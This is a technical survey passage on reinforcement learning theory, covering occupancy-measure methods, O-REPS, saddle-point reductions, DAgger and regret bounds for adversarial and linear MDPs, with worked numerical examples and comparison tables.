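A policy's value, $\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_{s,a}\mu(s,a)\,r(s,a)$, is linear in its discounted occupancies $\mu(s,a)$. Nonnegative numbers $\mu(s,a)$ are the occupancy measure of some policy exactly when they satisfy a flow constraint in every state:

$$\sum_a\mu(s,a)=(1-\gamma)\rho(s)+\gamma\sum_{s',a'}P(s\mid s',a')\,\mu(s',a').$$

The left side is how often the agent is in $s$. The right side adds up the ways to get there, by starting in $s$ or by arriving from somewhere else. In the earlier two-state example, where $\gamma=0.5$ and every run starts in state 1, the constraints are

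$$\mu(1,L)+\mu(1,R)=0.5+0.5\,[\mu(1,L)+\mu(2,R)],$$
$$\mu(2,L)+\mu(2,R)=0.5\,[\mu(1,R)+\mu(2,L)],$$

and the value is $2\,[0.1\,\mu(1,L)+\mu(2,L)]$. Two equations for four nonnegative numbers leave a flat two-dimensional shape, in this case a triangle.

| Policy at the corner | μ(1,L) | μ(1,R) | μ(2,L) | μ(2,R) | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L in state 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 |
| R in state 1, L in state 2 | 0 | ½ | ½ | 0 | 1 |
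| R in both states | 0 | ⅔ | 0 | ⅓ | 0 |

Ordinary policy gradient can get stuck at the first corner if the agent plays R in state 2. A learner that optimizes over occupancies doesn't get stuck there, because the value rises steadily along the edge from the first corner to the second.

Normalising within each state turns an occupancy measure back into a policy:

$$\pi(a\mid s)=\frac{\mu(s,a)}{\sum_b\mu(s,b)}.$$

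In a state with zero occupancy, the policy can take any action. For example, averaging the occupancies of the uniform policy and the best policy gives 3/16, 7/16, 5/16 and 1/16, in the table's order. The corresponding policy plays R in state 1 with probability 0.7 and L in state 2 with probability 0.83. Its value is 0.6625, halfway between 0.325 and 1. Averaging the action probabilities instead gives each of these two actions probability 0.75, and the resulting policy has a value of 0.594.

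Because the set of occupancy measures is convex, the learner can also maximise concave objectives. *Online Convex Optimization in Adversarial Markov Decision Processes* (Rosenberg and Mansour, 2019) uses this for criteria such as the worst result under several loss functions.

### Relative entropy policy search

Zimin and Neu (2013), in *Online Learning in Episodic Markovian Decision Processes by Relative Entropy Policy Search*, study episodes of $H$ steps whose rewards may change from one episode to the next. The agent knows the transition probabilities. The states come in layers, one per step, and the occupancies $q(s,a)$ in each layer sum to 1. Their algorithm, O-REPS, is mirror descent over all $q$ that satisfy the flow constraints:

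$$q_{k+1}=\arg\max_q\Big\{\eta\langle r_k,q\rangle-\sum_{s,a}q(s,a)\ln\frac{q(s,a)}{q_k(s,a)}\Big\}.$$

Without the constraints, the solution would multiply each $q_k(s,a)$ by $e^{\eta r_k(s,a)}$, as Hedge does. But this could give a state more weight than the agent can bring to it from the layer before, so the algorithm has to project the result back onto the feasible set. Zimin and Neu show that the projected solution is

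$$q_{k+1}(s,a)\propto q_k(s,a)\exp\Big(\eta r_k(s,a)+\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,w(s')-w(s)\Big),$$

normalised within each layer. The numbers $w(s)$, one per state, come from an unconstrained convex minimisation. They act as values, and the exponent has the form of an advantage. The algorithm of Even-Dar and colleagues has a similar update, but takes its values from the Bellman equations of the current policy.

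The usual mirror descent argument bounds the regret over $K$ episodes by

$$\frac{H\ln(SA/H)}{\eta}+\eta HK,\qquad\text{which becomes}\qquad 2H\sqrt{K\ln(SA/H)}$$

with the best learning rate. Here $S$ counts the states of all layers together. Hedge at every state has the earlier bound of $H^2\sqrt{K\ln A/2}$. Its instability term grows as $H^3$ because it squares Q-values, which can be as large as $H$, at each of $H$ steps. O-REPS only squares single rewards.

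With 10 actions, 10 states per layer and 10,000 episodes of 10 steps, the regret bounds are about 4,300 for O-REPS and 10,700 for Hedge. With 100 steps per episode, they are 43,000 and 1.07 million. The Hedge bound is then vacuous, since no policy can earn more than a million in total.

Under bandit feedback, O-REPS has regret of at most $2\sqrt{HSAK\ln(SA/H)}$. Zimin and Neu also describe MDPs on which every algorithm has regret of at least $0.03H\sqrt{K\ln(SA)}$ with full information, so little improvement is possible in general.

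### The extra factor of the horizon

Part of the gap between the two approaches came from the analysis of the per-state method. A Q-value includes all later rewards, so bounding the instability at each state separately counts the same late rewards repeatedly.

*Improved Regret via Variance-Aware Policy Optimization in Adversarial MDPs* reduces the per-state bound from order $H^2\sqrt K$ to $\sqrt{H^3K}$. It uses a sharper Hedge bound whose instability term depends on the variance of the Q-values under the learner's action probabilities. Along the learner's path, these variances sum to at most $H^2$ per episode, because they are parts of the variance of one total reward between 0 and $H$. However, the regret decomposition weights them by how often the *comparator* visits each state. The algorithm therefore adds a bonus to the rewards equal to $\eta$ times the variance in each state. The comparator's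 bonus cancels its instability term, leaving only the bonus on the learner's path.

The same paper proves that the remaining factor of $\sqrt H$ is unavoidable when the number of states is exponentially large in $H$, because the best possible order is then $\sqrt{H^3K\ln A}$. In that case $\ln(SA/H)$ is about $H\ln A$, so the bound for O-REPS is no better.

Li and Tsuchiya (2026), in *Closing the Horizon Gap in Policy Optimization for Adversarial MDPs*, treat bandit feedback. They lower the per-state bound from order $\sqrt{H^3SAK}$ to $\sqrt{HS(H+A)K}$, which matches O-REPS if there are at least as many actions as steps. In terms of rewards, their update chooses the policy that maximises

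$$\mathbb E_\pi\Big[\sum_{h=1}^H\Big(r(s_h,a_h)-\frac1\eta\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid s_h)\,\|\,\pi_k(\cdot\mid s_h)\big)\Big)\Big].$$

This is a single optimisation over occupancy measures, but working backwards from the last step solves it with one Hedge update per state. The only change is that a state's value is $\frac1\eta\ln\sum_a\pi_k(a\mid s)e^{\eta\tilde Q(s,a)}$ instead of the average Q-value, where $\tilde Q$ is the reward plus the expected value of the next state under the same rule. The penalty compares action probabilities within states, while the O-REPS penalty also compares how often the two policies visit each state. Choosing a whole policy and choosing actions state by state are therefore less distinct than they seem.

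### A game between occupancies and values

If the agent doesn't know the transitions, it can't check the flow constraints. Cheng, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *A Reduction from Reinforcement Learning to No-Regret Online Learning*, replace the constraints with a second player. One player picks any distribution $\mu$ over state-action pairs, and the other picks a function $V$ with values between 0 and $1/(1-\gamma)$. The first wants to maximise, and the second to minimise,

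$$\mathcal L(V,\mu)=(1-\gamma)\sum_s\rho(s)V(s)+\sum_{s,a}\mu(s,a)\Big[r(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb E_{s'}[V(s')]-V(s)\Big].$$

If $\mu$ gives a state more weight than flows into it, the second player can lower $\mathcal L$ by raising $V$ there. At equilibrium, $\mu$ is the occupancy measure $\mu^\star$ of an optimal policy and $V$ is the optimal value function.

Cheng and colleagues treat the pair $(V_t,\mu_t)$ as the choice of a single online learner. Its regret against a fixed pair $(V',\mu')$ is

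$$\sum_{t=1}^T\big[\mathcal L(V_t,\mu')-\mathcal L(V',\mu_t)\big].$$

Earlier work used the equilibrium as the comparator, but a policy can have low regret against the equilibrium and still perform badly. In a counterexample from the paper, three states lie in a row, and the agent can move left, move right or stay. Moving right always earns 1, even at the right-hand end, and the other actions earn nothing. Runs start uniformly over the states, and $\gamma=0.9$. Suppose $\mu$ plays "right" in states 1 and 3 and "stay" in state 2, and puts 93% of its weight on state 1. The resulting policy gets stuck in state 2 and loses 6.33 out of a possible 10. It spends 63% of its discounted time in state 2, but its regret against the equilibrium is 0.033 per round because $\mu$ gives that state a weight of only 3.3%.

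A general conversion from this kind of regret to policy quality therefore loses a factor of $S/(1-\gamma)$ when the start distribution is uniform, and it needs an extra constraint on $\mu$. The sample bound grows with the square of this factor, so with 100 states and $\gamma=0.9$ the data requirement is a million times larger.

The solution is to use $(V^{\hat\pi},\mu^\star)$ as the comparator instead, where $\hat\pi$ is the policy obtained by normalising $\hat\mu$, the average of the $\mu_t$.

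1. Since $\mu^\star$ satisfies the flow constraints, the terms with $V$ cancel, and $\mathcal L(V_t,\mu^\star)=(1-\gamma)V^{\pi^\star}(\rho)$ for every $V_t$.
2. With $V^{\hat\pi}$ as the value function, the square bracket in $\mathcal L$ is the advantage under $\hat\pi$. The advantages average to zero in each state, however $\hat\mu$ weights the states. Hence $\mathcal L(V^{\hat\pi},\hat\mu)=(1-\gamma)V^{\hat\pi}(\rho)$.
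3. $\mathcal L$ is linear in $\mu$, so averaging over the rounds gives
$$V^{\pi^\star}(\rho)-V^{\hat\pi}(\rho)=\frac{\mathrm{Regret}_T(V^{\hat\pi},\mu^\star)}{(1-\gamma)\,T}.$$

The comparator depends on the algorithm's own output. This is allowed in online learning because a regret bound that holds for every comparator also holds for one picked after the algorithm has run.

For the algorithm itself, Cheng and colleagues use mirror descent with squared distance for $V$ and KL divergence for $\mu$. A simulator that can sample the next state from any state-action pair provides the gradients. Each round uses one pair drawn from $\mu_t$ and one drawn uniformly, so nobody has to estimate the transition matrix. Up to logarithms, the method finds a policy with error $\varepsilon$ from

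$$\frac{SA}{(1-\gamma)^4\varepsilon^2}$$

samples. With 100 states, 10 actions, $\gamma=0.9$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, that is $10^9$, ignoring constants. Model-based methods and a version of Q-learning achieve the same order, so the gain is in simplicity more than in data.

*Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Data Coverage* (2025) combines the two approaches. One no-regret player chooses occupancy weights, and the policy player can run NPG at every state.

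### Copying an expert

In imitation learning, the agent tries to match an expert and may never see a reward. Behaviour cloning trains a policy on states that the expert visited. If this policy disagrees with the expert in a fraction $\varepsilon$ of those states, it can lose up to $H^2\varepsilon$ reward per episode, because one mistake can lead to unfamiliar states where it makes many more.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, assume that the agent can ask the expert what to do in the states it reaches itself. Their algorithm, DAgger, repeats three steps:

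1. Run the current policy $\pi_i$ and record the states it visits. (The first round can use the expert.)
2. Ask the expert for the right action in each of these states.
3. Train the next policy on all the data collected so far.

In online learning terms, the learner picks a whole policy $\pi_i$ in each round $i$, and the loss of a policy $\pi$ is its average disagreement with the expert over the states that $\pi_i$ visits. Step 3 is follow-the-leader, which has low regret because the theorem assumes a strongly convex training loss. After $N$ rounds, at least one of the learner's policies has a loss of at most $\varepsilon_N+\gamma_N$ on the states it visits, where $\gamma_N$ is the average regret and $\varepsilon_N$ is the average loss of the best single policy on the states from all rounds.

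The performance difference lemma turns this into a bound on reward. With $\pi^E$ as the expert and $Q^E_h$ as the expert's Q-values at step $h$,

$$V^{\pi^E}-V^{\pi}=\sum_{h=1}^H\mathbb E_{s_h\sim\pi}\big[Q^E_h(s_h,\pi^E)-Q^E_h(s_h,\pi)\big].$$

This version of the lemma was no use to per-state learners, but it works here because DAgger's loss already averages over the states of the current policy, and because the agent never has to know the expert's Q-values. The bracket is zero where the agent agrees with the expert. Elsewhere it is at most $u$, the most harm one wrong action can do if the expert takes over afterwards.

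After about $uH$ rounds, up to constant and logarithmic factors, the best policy in the sequence is therefore worse than the expert by at most $uH\varepsilon_N$ plus a constant. With $H=100$, an error of 0.001 and $u=2$, the main term is 0.2, compared with 10 for behaviour cloning. If a single mistake can ruin the rest of the episode, $u$ is close to $H$ and the advantage disappears. The guarantee also compares the policy only with the expert, who may be far from optimal.

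Ross and colleagues tested the idea on a racing game, with one lap of training data per round. Behaviour cloning did not improve with more laps, because a good driver's laps contain almost no examples of recovering from a mistake. After 15 rounds, DAgger's policy no longer fell off the track.

According to *Learning Equilibria from Data* (2025), Foster and colleagues showed in 2024 that behaviour cloning with a logarithmic loss can avoid the dependence on the horizon in some settings, and that querying the expert can't improve on it in the worst case without further assumptions. But queries do help when the expert's answers are noisy. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (2026) finds that the difficulty of learning from fixed demonstrations can then grow exponentially with the horizon, but only polynomially with queries.

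If the expert is unavailable, the learner can use the saddle-point game instead. *Efficient Performance Bounds for Primal-Dual Reinforcement Learning from Demonstrations* (Kamoutsi, Banjac and Lygeros, 2021) adds the unknown cost function to the game as another variable, and its method learns from fixed demonstrations and a simulator.

### Horizon, computation and neural networks

The guarantees in this table measure different things, so only the first two rows are directly comparable. Both give regret bounds, without logarithmic factors, for known transitions and full information.

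| Method | Dependence on the horizon | Work per round | Neural networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedge at every state | $H^2\sqrt K$, or $\sqrt{H^3K}$ with the variance bonus | closed form, given Q-values | easy to approximate |
| O-REPS | $H\sqrt K$ | convex problem with one unknown per state | no direct version |
| Cheng and colleagues | samples grow as $1/(1-\gamma)^4$ | two simulator queries and a projection | possible, but without the regret guarantee |
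| DAgger | gap of $uH\varepsilon_N$ to the expert | expert labels and supervised training | direct |

O-REPS needs much more computation when the agent also has to learn the transitions. *Optimistic Policy Optimization with Bandit Feedback* (2020) states that the convex problem then has $HS^2A$ variables per episode, where $S$ now counts the states at one step. With 10 steps, 1,000 states and 10 actions, that is 100 million variables. *Online learning in MDPs with linear function approximation and bandit feedback* (2020) gives an efficient algorithm related to O-REPS for problems with $d$ known features. Its regret bound grows as $\sqrt{dHK}$ times a factor that depends on the distance between the starting distribution and the optimal one.

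A per-state update changes only the action probabilities in each state, and a neural network can output these for any state. An occupancy measure has to satisfy the flow constraints in all states at once, and a network's output generally won't. The saddle-point game drops these constraints, and Cheng and colleagues bound the extra error for any function class, including a network with one output for $V$ and another for $\mu$. But the loss is not convex in the network's weights, so standard algorithms have no regret guarantee. For large problems, Cheng and colleagues prove their sample bound with linear features instead.

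DAgger has the same theoretical gap with neural networks, but in practice it needs only a supervised learning method. *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (2026) applies it to language model agents, which learn from a teacher's actions in states the agents reach themselves.

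## What can be guaranteed when the rewards change adversarially?

An agent whose rewards change arbitrarily from episode to episode can still have regret of order $\sqrt K$ against the best fixed policy, even if it has to learn the transitions and sees only the rewards on its own path. For six years, the best upper bound on this regret was a factor of $\sqrt S$ above the lower bound. Several papers closed the gap in November 2026. However, the matching bounds become meaningful only after billions of episodes, even for a fairly small problem.

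### The setting

An adversarial MDP has fixed transitions but a new reward function $r_k$ in each of $K$ episodes. Every episode starts in the same state and lasts $H$ steps, and $S$ counts the states of all steps together. The agent doesn't know the transitions and gets bandit feedback, so it observes only the rewards of the state-action pairs it visits. Its cumulative regret is

$$\max_\pi\sum_{k=1}^K\big(V_k^{\pi}(s_1)-V_k^{\pi_k}(s_1)\big),$$

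where $V_k$ is the value under $r_k$. Most results below assume that the opponent fixes all the reward functions before the first episode. Even-Dar and colleagues had studied an easier case, in which the agent knows the transitions and sees every reward.

No algorithm can guarantee regret below order $H\sqrt{SAK}$. Zhang (2026) points out in *B²OMD* that the hard examples used to prove this bound all have the same fixed rewards and differ only in their transitions. The bound therefore holds even for an agent that sees every reward. If the agent knows the transitions, O-REPS achieves order $\sqrt{HSAK}$ with bandit feedback.

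The running example in this section has $S=100$, $A=10$, $H=10$ and $K=1{,}000{,}000$. Without constants and logarithms, the lower bound is 316,000 and the O-REPS bound is 100,000. An agent that receives no reward has regret of at most $HK$, or 10 million, so a larger bound is vacuous.

### Importance weighting

An agent that tries one action learns nothing about the rewards of the others. Importance weighting compensates by counting each observation more heavily the less likely it was. The algorithms here apply it to lost reward, $1-r$. Let $L_{k,h}$ be the reward lost from step $h$ to the end of episode $k$. For a pair $(s,a)$ at step $h$, the estimate is

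$$\hat L_k(s,a)=\frac{\mathbb 1[\text{episode }k\text{ visits }(s,a)]\;L_{k,h}}{q^{\pi_k}(s,a)},$$

where $q^{\pi_k}(s,a)$ is the probability that $\pi_k$ visits the pair. If this probability is 0.01 and the agent loses 5 after a visit, the estimate is 500 in that episode and 0 in episodes without a visit. It averages 5, as it should.

One difficulty is that the visit probability depends on the transitions, which the agent doesn't know. Another is that the estimates are very noisy in rarely visited states. The instability term in Hedge's regret bound can be as large as $\eta H^2A/q^{\pi_k}(s)$ per episode in these states. The performance difference lemma weights this term by how often the comparator visits the state, which may be far more often than the learner does.

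### How confidence sets cost a factor of √S

Jin and colleagues (2020) handled the unknown probabilities with an algorithm called UOB-REPS. It keeps a confidence set of transition models that fit the data, and runs mirror descent over the occupancy measures these models allow. In the importance weights, it replaces the unknown visit probability with the largest value it takes under any model in the set. The estimated losses are then too low on average, which makes the algorithm optimistic.

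Zhang traces the extra $\sqrt S$ in the algorithm's regret to two errors. The denominators in the importance weights are too large, and the algorithm's chosen occupancy measure belongs to a slightly wrong model. The proof bounds both errors by the distance between next-state distributions.

Suppose an action leads to one of $n$ equally likely states, and the agent has tried it $N$ times. Each estimated probability is off by about $\sqrt{1/(nN)}$, so the $n$ errors add up to about $\sqrt{n/N}$. With 25 next states and 10,000 trials, the total is about 0.05. But the estimated average of any single function with values between −1 and 1 is typically off by at most 0.01. The proof uses the larger figure, which is the error for the worst such function, although the regret depends only on the value functions that actually occur. Summing this error over all states and episodes gives a regret bound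 of order $HS\sqrt{AK}$, or 3.2 million in the running example.

### Dilated bonuses

Per-state learners can cancel the noise in rarely visited states with a bonus, as the variance-aware method did for full information. Suppose the agent pays itself a bonus $b_k(s)$ in each state. Write $V^\pi(f)$ for the value of $\pi$ under a reward function $f$. For any bonus,

$$V^{\pi^\star}(r_k)-V^{\pi_k}(r_k)=\big[V^{\pi^\star}(r_k+b_k)-V^{\pi_k}(r_k+b_k)\big]-V^{\pi^\star}(b_k)+V^{\pi_k}(b_k).$$

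The learners control the term in square brackets. Their bound on it includes the instability of each state, weighted by how often the comparator visits that state. Setting $b_k(s)$ equal to the instability at $s$ means that $V^{\pi^\star}(b_k)$ exactly cancels this weighted sum, leaving $V^{\pi_k}(b_k)$, the bonuses on the learner's own path. If the learner visits a state in one episode out of 1,000 and the comparator visits it in every episode, the instability is $1{,}000\,\eta H^2A$, but the bonus contributes only $\eta H^2A$ per episode on average to $V^{\pi_k}(b_k)$.

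However, future bonuses enter the Q-values and add instability of their own. Luo, Wei and Lee (2021) compensate by enlarging the bonuses slightly at every step. Their dilated bonus is

$$B_k(s,a)=b_k(s)+\Big(1+\frac1H\Big)\max_{P}\;\mathbb E_{s'\sim P(\cdot\mid s,a),\;a'\sim\pi_k}\big[B_k(s',a')\big],$$

where the maximum is over the confidence set. The lemma behind it, as stated by Li, Tsuchiya and Yamanishi (2026), in *Policy Optimization Achieves Data-Dependent Regret Bounds in MDPs with Unknown Transitions*, allows the learners extra instability of up to $1/H$ times the bonuses ahead. In return, the final bound contains three times the bonuses on the learner's path. The cost is modest because enlarging a bonus at each of $H$ steps multiplies it by at most $(1+1/H)^H$, which is less than 2.72.

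Luo and colleagues' algorithm has regret of order $H^2S\sqrt{AK}$, because its importance weights still come from confidence sets. In October 2026, Li and Tsuchiya's *Closing the Horizon Gap in Policy Optimization for Adversarial MDPs* removed a factor of $H$, so that per-state learners match the regret of UOB-REPS.

### Waiting for future episodes

To evaluate $\pi_k$ without a transition model, the agent needs fresh episodes of $\pi_k$, because past episodes come from other policies and $\pi_k$ depends on what happened in them. Freezing the policy to collect more data would slow learning. *Introducing Feedback Delays to Non-Delayed Adversarial MDPs* (Kulkarni, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) instead lets the policy keep changing and uses later episodes to evaluate $\pi_k$.

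1. When episode $k$ visits $(s,a)$ at step $h$, the agent stores the lost reward $L_{k,h}$.
2. It accepts each later episode $j$ with probability
$$\frac12\prod_{i\le h}\frac{\pi_k(a_{j,i}\mid s_{j,i})}{\pi_j(a_{j,i}\mid s_{j,i})}.$$
The unknown transition probabilities cancel in this ratio. Up to step $h$, the accepted episodes look exactly like episodes of $\pi_k$.
3. The learner at $s$ receives half the stored loss in every later episode, up to and including the first accepted one that visits $(s,a)$ again.

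Each later episode ends the wait with probability $q^{\pi_k}(s,a)/2$. If the visit probability $q^{\pi_k}(s,a)$ is 0.01 and the stored loss is 5, the wait lasts 200 episodes on average. The learner receives 2.5 in each of those episodes, for an average total of 500, the same as with exact importance weights.

The acceptance probability can't exceed 1, so the policies must stay close during the wait. With learning rate $\eta$, they stay close for about $1/(\eta H^3)$ episodes, which rules out pairs with a visit probability below about $\eta H^3$. In the running example, this threshold is about 0.001, ignoring constants. The agent treats these rare pairs as if they lost no reward, and a bonus of up to $H$ covers the error. These bonuses add little to the regret because the agent rarely visits the pairs.

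The learners also act on old information while they wait. Since the policies change slowly, this costs only about $H$ times as much as the noise in exact importance weights. Kulkarni and colleagues prove regret of order

$$H^{5/2}\sqrt{SAK}+H^4S^2A,$$

which was the first bound in this setting to grow as $\sqrt S$. Confidence sets still decide which pairs count as rare, but their width affects only the second term, which doesn't grow with $K$. The method can also handle feedback that really does arrive late. If the delays of all episodes add up to $D$ episodes, the regret rises by order $H^3\sqrt D$.

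### Freezing one state at a time

Orin Levy and colleagues describe a simpler method, SN-PO, in *Improved Regret in Adversarial MDPs via Model-Free Self-Normalized Policy Optimization*. SN-PO freezes the action probabilities separately for each state, for a block of episodes that is longer if the state is rarely visited. It then uses the state's visit frequency during the block in place of the unknown visit probability.

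1. The agent splits the episodes into long periods. A state with too few visits in the previous period is inactive, so its action probabilities stay as they are.
2. Every other state divides the period into blocks long enough to expect a fixed number of visits, which grows only logarithmically with $K$.
3. For a block of $\Lambda$ episodes in which the state receives $N$ visits, let $\Sigma(a)$ be the total reward lost after taking $a$ there. The estimated loss for the whole block is
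$$\frac{\Lambda}{N}\cdot\frac{\Sigma(a)}{\pi(a\mid s)}.$$
4. At the end of the block, the state takes one mirror descent step with this estimate.

Suppose an agent visits a state 50 times in a block of 1,024 episodes and takes an action there with probability 0.2. If the losses after that action add up to 40, the estimate is $(1{,}024/50)\times(40/0.2)=4{,}096$, or 4 per episode. Changing rewards do not bias the estimate as long as the other states' policies stay fixed, because a visit is then equally likely to fall in any episode of the block.

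The other states update during the block, so SN-PO limits the bias in two further ways. Its mirror descent uses a logarithmic barrier as the regulariser, which changes each action probability by only a small percentage at a time. Its block lengths are powers of two and the blocks are aligned, so the only updates inside a block come from blocks that lie entirely within it. The bias is then a small fraction of the estimated loss. To offset this bias, SN-PO discounts later losses slightly at each step. It also stops counting losses at the first inactive state, as if the agent earned the maximum reward from there on.

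SN-PO has regret of order $H^{7/4}\sqrt{SAK}$ with high probability, with no additive term. It needs no transition model and stores only a few numbers per state-action pair. The leading term of its regret bound is smaller than that of UOB-REPS when $S$ exceeds $H^{3/2}$, which is about 32 in the running example. Levy and colleagues also give a version for agents that observe only the total reward of each episode, and its regret is of order $H^{11/4}\sqrt{SAK}$.

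### Matching the lower bound

Both algorithms that reach $H\sqrt{SAK}$ choose whole occupancy measures. *Minimax Optimal Regret Bound for Adversarial MDPs with Unknown Transitions* (Li and Tsuchiya, 2026) uses FTRL and removes both errors that confidence sets had caused.

1. *Fix the transition estimates.* The algorithm ignores a transition until it has observed it a set number of times. It then estimates the transition's probability once and never changes the estimate.

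2. *Choose a policy.* FTRL picks an occupancy measure that satisfies the flow constraints and is consistent with these estimates up to a small relative error. Its regulariser combines negative entropy with logarithmic barriers, which keep the relative change in each occupancy small.

3. *Deliver losses gradually.* Each observed loss gets a weight $w$, which starts at 1. In every later episode, FTRL receives the loss times $w/c$, where $c$ is a logarithmic factor. The algorithm then multiplies $w$ by $1-(\tilde q+\gamma)/c$. Here $\tilde q$ estimates the old policy's visit probability $q$ from the new episode, using the same action-probability ratios as Kulkarni and colleagues, and $\gamma$ is a small constant. Over an unlimited number of episodes, the expected sum of the delivered fractions is
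$$\frac1c\sum_{m=0}^\infty\Big(1-\frac{q+\gamma}{c}\Big)^m=\frac{1}{q+\gamma},$$
which is almost the exact importance weight.

4. *Charge for errors in the model.* Suppose the model predicts an average future loss of 3 after some action, but the next state has a future loss of 4. The difference of 1 is a temporal difference error. The algorithm adds a weighted version of it to the losses that FTRL receives, so FTRL's regret bound also covers the effect of the wrong model. This involves only the value function in use, whereas the older proof allowed for the worst possible one.

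With high probability, the regret is at most of order

$$H\sqrt{SAK}+H^2S^3A^2\max\{SA,H^2\},$$

up to logarithms. Li and Tsuchiya used several OpenAI and Anthropic models to help develop and check the proofs. They leave open whether per-state learners can reach the same rate.

Zhang's B²OMD reaches the same leading term by modifying UOB-REPS. It keeps each policy for $2\lceil S/H\rceil$ episodes (20 in the running example) and uses the two halves for different estimates, so that their errors are independent. It uses these estimates to build a correction that turns the loss into approximately the current policy's advantage.

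In UOB-REPS, the transition error multiplies the whole value function. The correction leaves only the product of the transition error and the error in the estimated values. Each error shrinks like $1/\sqrt N$ after $N$ visits, so their product shrinks like $1/N$. Over a million visits, errors of $1/\sqrt N$ add up to about 2,000, while errors of $1/N$ add up to about 14. B²OMD's bound holds only for expected regret and has an additive term of order $S^5A$.

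### The bounds at a million episodes

The table evaluates the bounds for the running example, without constants or logarithms.

| Algorithm | Leading term | Value | Additive term | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UOB-REPS (Jin and colleagues) | $HS\sqrt{AK}$ | 3.2 million | lower order | |
| Dilated bonuses (Luo and colleagues) | $H^2S\sqrt{AK}$ | 32 million | lower order | |
| *Closing the Horizon Gap* | $HS\sqrt{AK}$ | 3.2 million | $S^3A$ | 10 million |
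| Kulkarni and colleagues | $H^{5/2}\sqrt{SAK}$ | 10 million | $H^4S^2A$ | 10⁹ |
| SN-PO | $H^{7/4}\sqrt{SAK}$ | 1.8 million | none | |
| Li and Tsuchiya | $H\sqrt{SAK}$ | 0.32 million | $H^2S^3A^2\max\{SA,H^2\}$ | 10¹³ |
| B²OMD | $H\sqrt{SAK}$ | 0.32 million | $S^5A$ | 10¹¹ |
| Lower bound | $H\sqrt{SAK}$ | 0.32 million | | |

SN-PO has the best regret bound here, at 1.8 per episode out of a possible 10. But this figure omits a logarithmic factor of about 57 at 99% confidence, and it uses $H^{7/4}$, whereas the full theorem has $H^2$ for a horizon this short. With both corrections, the bound on total regret is about 180 million. Even with a constant of 1, the bound falls below the maximum possible regret only after about 600 million episodes.

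The two bounds with optimal rates become useful only after many more episodes. With the additive terms included, B²OMD's bound falls below the trivial bound $HK$ after about $10^{10}$ episodes and below SN-PO's after about $5\times10^{15}$. Li and Tsuchiya's bound does so after about $10^{12}$ and $5\times10^{19}$ episodes, respectively.

Li and Tsuchiya's large additive term comes partly from the algorithm itself, so it isn't simply the result of a loose proof. With its stated settings, the algorithm uses a transition only after observing it more than $10^{13}$ times. In a run of a million episodes, no transition would be observed that often, and the algorithm would learn only from the rewards of the first step. The result establishes how the best possible regret grows in the long run, but SN-PO is more useful for a problem of this size.

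### Bounds that depend on the rewards

Worst-case bounds ignore any regularity in the rewards. With known transitions, Li and colleagues replace the number of episodes with measures of how difficult the rewards are:

- $L^\star$ is the total reward that the best fixed policy loses.
- $Q_\infty$ adds up the squared distances of the reward functions from a fixed baseline, using the largest distance at each step.
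- $V_1$ adds up all the changes in reward between consecutive episodes.

Their algorithm based on occupancy measures has regret of order

$$\sqrt{SA\,\min\{L^\star,\;HK-L^\star,\;Q_\infty,\;V_1\}},$$

and doesn't need to know any of these numbers in advance. If the best policy loses only 1% of the possible reward in the running example, $L^\star$ is 100,000 and the bound is 10,000, a tenth of the O-REPS bound. The per-state version of the algorithm is worse by a factor of $H$. Li and colleagues also prove lower bounds of $\sqrt{SAL^\star}$ and $\sqrt{SAQ_\infty}$, so the dependence on these two measures is nearly optimal. If the rewards are in fact independent draws from a fixed distribution, the same algorithms have regret that grows only polylogarithmically with $K$.

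The same three authors later extended the per-state approach to unknown transitions. Their bound then has a further term of order $\sqrt{S^2A\,Q_{\mathrm{trans}}}$, where

$$Q_{\mathrm{trans}}=\sum_{k=1}^K\sum_{s,a}q^{\pi_k}(s,a)\,\mathrm{Var}_{s'\sim P(\cdot\mid s,a)}\big[V_k^{\pi_k}(s')\big].$$

This term measures how much the agent's future reward depends on which state comes next. It is zero if all possible next states are equally good, since errors in the transition model then do no harm.

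Li and colleagues show that a term of this kind is unavoidable. In the hard examples for the lower bound $H\sqrt{SAK}$, the rewards never change, so $Q_\infty$ and $V_1$ are both zero. Even with predictable rewards, then, the agent still incurs regret from learning the transitions. A small $L^\star$ still helps, because an agent that loses little reward can't have very different values in the states it often reaches. In the worst case, the new bound is again of order $H^2S\sqrt{AK}$, which doesn't improve on dilated bonuses.

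### Linear MDPs

In a linear MDP with $d$ features, regret bounds need not depend on the number of states. With full information, Cassel and Rosenberg's 2024 algorithm has regret of order $\sqrt K$ when the rewards change. With bandit feedback, the regret bounds of efficient algorithms had only improved from order $K^{14/15}$ in 2021 to $K^{3/4}$ in 2024.

*A Computationally Efficient and Rate-Optimal Algorithm for Adversarial Linear MDPs* (Liu, Wei and Zhou, October 2026) gave the first polynomial-time algorithm with $\sqrt K$ regret. The algorithm represents each policy by a vector of $dH$ numbers, its average features at each step. A policy's expected reward is linear in this vector, so the agent could use an ordinary linear bandit algorithm if it knew which vectors are achievable, but that depends on the unknown transitions.

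The algorithm therefore maintains a larger convex set that, with high probability, contains all the achievable vectors. In each episode, it proposes $2dH$ points from this set. For each point, it either finds a mixture of policies that roughly produces those features, or proves that the point is not achievable and cuts it out of the set. After a cut, it proposes new points. Once it has a mixture for every point, it picks one of the policies at random and plays it for the episode.

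The expected regret is of order $d^5H^{9/2}\sqrt K$, and the agent needs to observe only the total reward of each episode. The methods of Kulkarni et al. and Levy et al., which need the reward of each step, have smaller regret bounds. Both methods group similar features into regions and treat each region as a state.

| Bound for linear MDPs | Order | Episodes until it falls below HK, for d = H = 10 |
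|---|---|---|
| Best earlier efficient method | $d^{3/2}H^3K^{3/4}$ | 10¹⁴ |
| Liu and colleagues | $d^5H^{9/2}\sqrt K$ | 10¹⁷ |
| Kulkarni and colleagues | $d^3H^4\sqrt K$ | 10¹² |
| Levy and colleagues | $(d^{3/2}H^{11/4}+d^{7/4}H^{9/4})\sqrt K$ | 8 million |

With these values, Liu and colleagues' bound is smaller than the older $K^{3/4}$ bound only after $10^{20}$ episodes. The lower bound is of order $dH^{3/2}\sqrt K$.

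### Why changing transitions are much harder

All these results require the transitions to stay the same. If the transitions change between episodes, the comparator's visit frequencies change too, so low regret at every state no longer implies low cumulative regret.

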